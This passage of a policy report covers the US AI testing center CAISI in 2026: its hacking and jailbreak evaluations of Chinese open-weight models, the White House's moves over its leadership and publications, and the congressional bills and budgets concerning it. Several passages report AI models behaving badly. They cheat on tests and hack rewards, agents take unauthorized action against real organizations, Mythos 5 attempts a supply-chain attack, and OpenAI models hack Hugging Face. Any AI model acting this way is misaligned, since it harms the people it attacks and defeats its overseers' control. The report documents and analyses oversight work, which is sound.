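The center examined misuse again in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Anyone could download the model's weights. CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17.

These are some of the percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Anthropic had released its Mythos Preview model only to selected cyber defenders.

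| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience: science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

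The center judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved building working attacks. It apparently recognized requests that sounded criminal but missed dangerous work that a security researcher might also ask for. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test measured only whether a model answered and in how much detail, so a detailed wrong answer counted against it as much as a correct one.

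The center tested whether GLM-5.2 could be hijacked, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. Attacks that the center's software tailored to each model worked sooner on GLM-5.2 than on closed American models. The center warned that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, so these results show only how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting it.

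A week later, the center and Britain's AI Security Institute published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, slightly higher than in the center's earlier report. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

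The two institutes also had the model attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28 or 29. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts.

That one success showed that a model whose weights would soon be public could break into a small, poorly defended network by itself, once someone had given it a way in. Real networks are often harder targets than the simulated one, which had no defenders and where the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

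Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14. On September 17 the center published an assessment that called it the "most cyber-capable open-weight" model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

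### The agreements of May 2026

The center also tests American models under voluntary agreements. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and had already renegotiated its older ones to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, the agreements cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which helps because a model that refuses a task may look less capable than it is.

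The center does seem to get early access to models. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, and two months later it reported scores for Mythos Preview, which most people could not use. But NIST did not announce how long before a launch a company must share a model. Nor did it say what happens if testers find a serious problem, mentioning only "voluntary product improvements".

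The public has seen only a handful of those evaluations. NIST's list of the center's work includes no separate evaluation of an American model since the two from 2024.

### Whether the tests favor American models

When the center published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department was supposed to promote American technology while also evaluating its foreign competitors, and his statement made it easy to suspect that the first role influenced the second.

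Some of the center's methods help American models. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, it ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the extra filters the companies add for public use. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might add to its online service, and acknowledged that tests of that service could give different results. This setup suited the center's purpose of measuring what an attacker could get, because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 without the filters. Z.ai could still fairly object that the center compared finished products with a bare model.

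The center seems to have taken care to make the ability tests fair. It used the settings that DeepSeek and Z.ai recommended and reproduced some of their published scores to check for mistakes. For the mathematics tests, it also used a special instruction from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. In the V4 Pro evaluation, it committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well.

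The center also published results unfavorable to American companies. In September 2025 it found that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, but by May 2026 it had reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

UK AISI's separate tests are the best check on CAISI's, although the two institutes work together. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model at hacking, and about as good as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. It put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

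The scores therefore look sound, and the bias is mainly in which results the center publishes. In 2024 the American institute published its embarrassing findings on Claude's safeguards. If the center found similar weaknesses in a new American model today, the public would probably not learn about them from the center.

There is still a good safety reason to test Chinese models. Z.ai can't recall GLM-5.3's weights, and people who worry about catastrophic misuse have warned about this kind of release for years.

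### Which risks remain

| Subject | Published tests in 2024 | Published tests since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Practice challenges | Practice challenges, attacks on real software flaws, a simulated network |
| Biology | Questions on laboratory skills | Whether models answer sensitive questions |
| AI that improves AI | Nine machine-learning tasks | General software tasks only |
| Safeguards | Claude | Chinese models, with American ones for comparison |
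| Agent hijacking | None | DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 |
| Political answers | None | Agreement with Chinese government narratives |
| Loss of human control | None | None |

The center now focuses mostly on hacking, and its hacking tests are much harder than the ones from 2024. It gives less attention to biology, at least in public. Its mandate still names chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, but its published evaluations cover them little or not at all. The center no longer runs the machine-learning tasks, which matters to catastrophic-risk experts because many of them worry about AI that speeds up its own development.

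### Better measurements

The center has also written guidance for other testers. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it requested comments on a draft about tests that a computer runs and scores. It has published a blog post about models that cheat on tests, which can inflate their scores. UK AISI found cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations.

On November 24, 2026 the center released a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person. It is taking comments until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) A benchmark shows what a model can do alone, whereas an uplift study shows whether it helps someone. The simplest design gives one group the model and another group only ordinary tools:

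uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

RAND used a similar comparison in its 2024 experiment on planning biological attacks. Such studies need many participants. Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers complete a task with a model and 8 of 40 complete it without one. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but the standard error is also almost 10 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Expert volunteers are expensive, and by the time researchers have recruited enough of them, developers may have released a better model.

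The draft takes up the kind of human study that the institute had suggested in its 2024 report on o1.

### The return of loss of control

Neither the center's current mandate nor Lutnick's June 2025 list mentions loss of human control. The subject came back through the Action Plan's work on incidents. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Their examples of malfunction included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

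In October the center went further in guidance it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, and so breaks limits meant to keep it on task or under human oversight. An agent that makes unauthorized payments on its own initiative would qualify, but a hijacked agent would not, because an attacker gave it instructions.

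Unlike the wording in Biden's order, the new definition does not require deception or any particular motive, so investigators can apply it by looking at what the agent did. This makes it easier to treat loss of control as one of the "demonstrable" risks the center is supposed to study.

The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents, most of which a catastrophic-risk expert could have proposed in 2024. Before an incident, a company should give agents only the access they need, block ways for them to copy model weights, and be able to stop them quickly. It should assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes, and monitor what they do. If something goes wrong, it should keep evidence. Before restarting an agent, the company should check that its containment works. It should also tell anyone affected, notify the government and share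 information publicly.

UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had, without permission, taken sustained action against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack.

The British institute also tests for this behavior directly. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. The American center has published no comparable test. It may have run some among its unpublished evaluations, but NIST has not said whether it has.

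## Who directs the center: appointments, secrecy and the White House

The center is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formally controls it. But in 2026, officials closer to Trump made some of the most important decisions about it. They reportedly forced out one director and told the center to stop publishing evaluations. Trump also gave the National Security Agency (NSA), not NIST, the power to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need early review.

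### The directors since 2025

For more than a year after Elizabeth Kelly left, NIST's presentations did not name a director for the center. Craig Burkhardt did not mention one when he listed NIST's leadership changes in June 2025. He was only the acting head of NIST, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt*, so neither the center nor NIST seems to have had a permanent leader.

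The center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, represented it in a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026). His slide listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. The slide did not mention biological weapons, although they were still part of the center's mandate.

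| Period | Head of the center | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to April 2026 | None named in NIST's presentations | Commerce chose Burns |
| April 20 to 23, 2026 | Collin Burns | Pushed out, according to anonymous sources; replaced during onboarding, according to Commerce |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Resigned |
| From July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | Still acting head in November |

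### The two accounts of Burns's removal

Burns was an alignment researcher. At OpenAI he had studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. He joined Anthropic in December 2024. He would have been the first director with a background in catastrophic risk.

According to anonymous sources cited by The Washington Post, Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Post's story. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* summarizes the same story, saying the White House acted after it "realized" where he had worked.

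Commerce described an ordinary change of plan. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Burns, then selected Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said Commerce had decided to go in a different direction. The article, published in the conservative Daily Signal, originally said that Burns would leave the center, but the outlet later withdrew the claim.

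The accounts differ on whether Burns had started and on who made the decision. The first difference may be a matter of wording, since people often begin work before they finish their paperwork. The second matters more, because if the Post's sources are right, the White House overruled the department that runs the center. Commerce gave no reason for changing its mind, so its account doesn't contradict the sources about the motive, but it also doesn't explain what the department learned in four days that it hadn't known when it chose him. The Post's version is probably closer to the truth, though it relies on anonymous sources.

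There was a reasonable case against appointing Burns. Anthropic was fighting the administration in court after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns had just left Anthropic and, as director, would have had to evaluate its models during that fight. He could have recused himself, but then the director would have had no say over one of the most important developers. But few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked at a handful of companies. If work at an out-of-favor company disqualifies someone, the center will struggle to hire experts, and those it does hire may worry about which company will fall out of favor next.

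### Fall and Raman

Fall was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He was not known for research on AI risk.

Fall took over shortly before the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In a statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. In June, he held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit.

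Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. But in April, a department spokesman had announced Fall as "the next Director" and did not describe the post as temporary. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department would not explain Fall's departure, so there is no good evidence that he left over a disagreement.

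Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by early November, and Raman was still running both NIST and the center. A former engineering dean at Purdue University, he became director of NIST on June 30, so he had to learn to run a large agency while also heading the center. The center needed someone with time to defend its work while several more powerful officials were competing for control of AI policy.

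### How Executive Order 14409 divides the work

Trump set up the new testing system in section 3 of an order he signed on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the system and requires them to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.

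They first had to create a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". If, for example, the benchmark had 100 software flaws and the threshold was 40 working attacks, a model that produced 45 would be covered. The real tasks and threshold are secret, and developers learn the results only "as appropriate".

The NSA's director determines which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defense officials. NIST, which is not on that list, can advise on how to build the test, but Trump gave it no stated role in the determination.

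The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is likely to be covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model under rules that protect its secrets.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defenses.

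Under the order, the government can have access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners, not before public release, as news reports often said. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would also be following the order. An earlier draft had a limit of 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

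Biden had divided the work similarly in 2024, telling the NSA to develop classified hacking tests and leaving unclassified testing to the institute. But he had made the institute the main contact for developers, whereas under Trump's order they can arrange early access without dealing with the center. Some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal.

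The order is also narrower than the center's work. Its benchmark covers only hacking, one of the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The order would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon. Testing for biological dangers still depends on the center's agreements with companies.

### Whether the system is voluntary

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, objected that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." Breaking Defense (2026), which quotes him, adds that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments. This is true of a model that anyone can buy or download, but the NSA would normally need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased one. The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, but a company might still fear it because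 customers could avoid a covered model or officials could use the label to justify restrictions under another law.

Trump addressed the fear of licensing by writing that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But this limit applies only to section 3, and other laws give the government stronger powers.

Later in June, Lutnick used one of those powers to impose export controls on Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the controls effectively took the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* says the controls in effect created a licensing regime that could extend to other companies.

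After that, developers had a good reason to volunteer, because they had seen what could happen to a model that worried the government. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and on July 21 Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The companies may also have wanted the help, and OpenAI had been sharing models since 2024.

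### What is known about the framework

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, but it would not release the text. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini described the document as a draft and could not tell whether it was final, though the White House had called it complete the day before. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

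Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Hiding the benchmark is reasonable because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to most of the framework, which is supposed to cover confidentiality, protection of trade secrets and the choice of partners. Publishing those rules would let outsiders see how long reviews usually last and whether every company gets the same terms, without helping anyone carry out a cyberattack.

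The secrecy also makes it impossible to judge how well the system works. The government has not published a list of the models covered or the companies that have joined. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether a government review under the framework would have caught this behavior.

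### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. The center could continue testing and share its results inside the government. Officials were reportedly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

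That worry would justify leaving some details out of a report. A description of exactly how a model broke into a system could help an attacker, but a score or a general warning usually would not. The instruction was also odd because, as of June, the center had not released a separate evaluation of an American model since 2024. The White House therefore had little about Mythos to suppress.

The best-documented objection came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. In a letter dated June 26, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work alongside the center. *Budd Calls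 for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented the request as a way to keep the country's competitive edge.

The center released its evaluation of GLM-5.2 three weeks after Budd's letter. By the end of November it had also published two guidance documents and results for two more Chinese models, according to NIST. Some reports in the autumn were therefore wrong to say that the center had stopped publishing altogether. The White House may have relaxed the instruction in July, or may never have meant it to cover Chinese models. Officials have not said which. Budd got the part of his request that he had argued for most specifically, since his examples were all evaluations of DeepSeek. The center still hasn't published its findings on the models most Americans use.

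### The second renaming and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump signed an order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directing the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allows. NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30, and the center had become CAISSI by late October.

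Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The new order applies the term to everything the law already defines as AI, including ordinary chatbots, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress.

This renaming changed less than the one in 2025, when Lutnick dropped some of the institute's tasks and added others. NIST now describes the center's job in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

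The Super Intelligence Force may matter more. Trump announced it on October 4 to coordinate federal policy and to deal with technology companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
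- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management

The four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The force has no statutory authority, so it can coordinate agencies but has no legal powers of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). None of the four comes from Commerce or NIST, and none is known for research on catastrophic risk. The center may still advise them, but it will have to persuade people who run other agencies.

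The force builds on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that leading technology companies made in September. Trump had asked for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. The center would be an obvious choice for that job because it already tests their models.

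### Reporting to the White House

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relies on two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, and it does not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

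The choice of office could make a big difference, because staff who report to "the White House" could get different instructions from different people. Cairncross, who helped stop the center's reports, had clashed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the government's response to AI. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not treating the problem urgently enough. Two of Trump's main AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had stepped back or announced plans to leave by the end of June.

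Critics told the Associated Press that officials could change or hide the center's findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope is to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests made the administration hard to trust on AI risks.

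There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, and in July the center published results for GLM-5.2 that did little to support Lutnick's claim that American AI dominates. But if officials kept the center from publishing a finding, there would be no such evidence. The June instruction shows that officials are willing to control what the center releases, and staff may have concluded from Burns's removal that their jobs depend on the White House's opinion of them. An informal arrangement may also leave no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

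Others think the center could gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to Trump. The center can't force a company to do anything, so its warnings matter only if someone with more power acts on them. In June, Lutnick and Bessent showed how quickly senior officials could act against a model that worried them. A technical team that can reach such officials directly might prevent more harm than one that publishes careful reports they don't read.

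So far the evidence supports the fear more than the hope. By November the center still had no permanent director, no seat among the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, and no sign of extra money. The center could also have both influence and openness. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry and has continued to publish unflattering results about American models, including OpenAI's.

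## Congress, legal authority and money

Lutnick could remake the institute by announcement because Congress had never passed a law creating it. The institute's supporters tried and failed to get such a law passed in 2024. A House committee approved a new version in June 2026, but the bill would leave some of the most important decisions to the officials who make them now.

### Why an announcement was enough

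In a 2020 law on AI research, Congress told NIST to study AI and help develop standards for it. The law allowed Commerce to set up an office for testing models but didn't require it to. No statute defined the AI Safety Institute's duties or set rules for choosing or dismissing its director. Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department had created the institute by announcement, so her successor, Howard Lutnick, could change its name and purpose the same way.

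NIST has a firmer legal basis than the center. Congress created NIST in 1901, and its director needs Senate confirmation, as the House Science Committee (2026) noted in a paper for a budget hearing. The center's head needs only the approval of superiors. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests more money for the center, but the center is on neither the current nor the proposed organization chart.

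### The bills of 2024

In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to authorize the institute, sponsored by Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican. In September the House Science Committee approved another, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). The House bill would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", a name that left out "safety" nine months before Lutnick removed the word from the institute's name.

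In October more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to authorize the institute before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers. The companies risked little by supporting the institute, since it would still have needed their consent to test anything.

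Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so both expired. There is no good evidence that any single reason was decisive. The House and Senate committees had approved different texts, and the letter arrived two weeks before an election. After Trump won, Republicans had little reason to quickly make a Biden-era office permanent. Their platform promised to repeal the 2023 order, which many people wrongly thought had created the institute. Ted Cruz, who had spent the summer investigating the experts' influence, was also about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee.

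### What Obernolte's 2026 bill would do

Obernolte introduced a new bill on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The bill builds on the work of a bipartisan task force he had co-led in the previous Congress, MeriTalk reported. Lofgren (2026) called it "critical legislation" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials.

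The table follows the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up and then amended.

| Subject | What the bill would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Commerce must set up the center inside NIST | The law expires after five years |
| Director | Commerce must appoint a qualified one within three months | No fixed term and no limit on dismissal |
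| Tests | The center must offer voluntary tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Companies can decline |
| Publication | An annual report to Congress on budget, goals, staffing gaps and new AI capabilities | The director "may" publish evaluations |
| White House | The director must have a place in any White House process on AI policy | Officials can ignore the advice |
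| Staff | Up to 15 experts exempt from normal pay rules, earning as much as the vice president | The commerce secretary chooses them |
| Money | Authorizes $20 million a year for 2027 through 2032 | Congress must still provide it each year |

The center would get no power to regulate. An earlier draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required it to publish its standards and guidelines, but the substitute dropped that requirement. Both versions made publishing evaluations optional.

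The bill would also keep information from companies confidential unless they agreed to release it, and bar any government in the United States from using it to regulate them. This would encourage companies to share more. But the bill doesn't make clear whether these rules cover the center's own test results. When testers break a model's safeguards, as they did with Claude in 2024, they produce the finding themselves, but only because the company gave them the model. A company that disliked the finding might argue that it could block publication.

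The committee adopted one change that matters to catastrophic-risk experts, an amendment by Representative George Whitesides on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, a subject missing from the center's published tests since 2025. Representative Valerie Foushee withdrew an amendment that, among other things, would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of threats, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The bill therefore covers a subject closely related to losing control of AI but does not mention loss of control itself.

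Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte's bill had seven cosponsors, five Republicans and two Democrats, according to PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act*. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

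Lieu's own bill would restore "safety" to the center's purpose, according to the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. Obernolte's Great American AI Act, a larger competing draft, would give the center $300 million over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It would also override many state AI laws, a provision that Democrats, labor groups and AI safety advocates oppose. Combining the funding with that provision might bring the center far more money, or leave it stuck in a fight that has little to do with testing.

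### Requests and appropriations

An authorization is a law that creates a program and sets how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money. Congress has never passed an authorization for the center, but it has appropriated money since March 2024, when it set aside up to $10 million for the institute. For 2025 Congress mostly extended the previous year's spending.

The administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million for 2026. A House panel rejected the cut, according to MeriTalk, and in January 2026 Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, well above its 2025 budget. More than a third of that was for projects that members of Congress had picked. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* shows that Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI, including "up to $10,000,000" for the center, which set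 a maximum but guaranteed no minimum. The instruction was in an explanatory statement, which agencies normally follow but which is not law.

For 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST by more than half, to $854 million, but sought a program increase for the center, the only part of NIST to get one in the request. NIST put the center's base at $11 million and requested $16 million more, for a total of $27 million. Of the increase, $11 million was for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations.

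The administration requested the extra money in April 2026. NIST predicted that the center would publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the money and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2029. Two months after the request, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing.

In an April letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations, including FAR.AI, Carnegie Mellon and Workday, also asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign this letter, though OpenAI separately urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

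The House Appropriations Committee finished its 2027 spending bill in May and set NIST's total $4 million below the request, according to the committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. In November, a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered amendments to provide $100 million and lift the limit of 15 experts, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, said the center should "perhaps" get even more than the amendments offered, but he did not want to endanger the bill (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The committee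 approved the bill with the $20 million unchanged.

### What $10 million buys

NIST's request shows what staff cost at federal pay. It lists 34 new posts, most of them for scientists and engineers earning $143,913 or $169,279. The average salary for all 34, including support staff, is about $145,500. Benefits add about 37 percent:

$145,500 × 1.37 ≈ $199,000 per person per year

NIST plans to spend about a third of the requested increase on pay and benefits, and most of the rest on contracts, services and equipment. With that mix, the $10 million would pay for about 16 full-time staff at the center. If the center spent all of it on people, it could employ about 50.

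Leading AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times these salaries, often with shares. The special pay in Obernolte's bill would narrow but not close the gap, and would cover only 15 people.

The budget for computing is also small. Suppose the center employed 20 people for $4 million and spent half of the remaining $6 million on renting advanced AI chips at $3 an hour each. It would get one million chip-hours, enough to run about 114 chips all year. That would be enough to test several open models at once, but far too little to reproduce a leading company's training run.

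*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, compares the center with Britain's AI Security Institute. The American budget is about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. Even the $27 million that the administration requested would be about a third of that. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in testing ability, because the American center can borrow specialists paid by the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy's laboratories. But these specialists have other jobs, and their agencies decide how much time they can spare.

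### Whether a statute would have protected the experts

When Lutnick renamed the institute, Brad Carson of ARI said lawmakers now had to give it enough "resources and authority". A statute seems the obvious way to protect an office that one official can remake. One test is whether Obernolte's 2026 text would have changed what happened to the institute if Congress had passed it two years earlier.

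Enacting the bill would have helped most in early 2025. Commerce could not legally have closed the institute, so the staff would have had less reason to fear losing it. The department could still have dismissed many of them, since most were on probation. In June 2025 Lutnick could not have changed the institute's legal name or dropped a duty listed in the law. But the duties in the bill closely resemble those he announced, so the law would mostly have protected work he kept.

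The bill would have changed little about the events of 2026. The commerce secretary could still have replaced Collin Burns after four days, because the bill sets no term for the director and doesn't limit dismissal. Officials could still have stopped the center's reports, because the bill makes them optional. Trump could still have let the National Security Agency decide which models need early review, although the center's director would have had the right to join the White House discussions.

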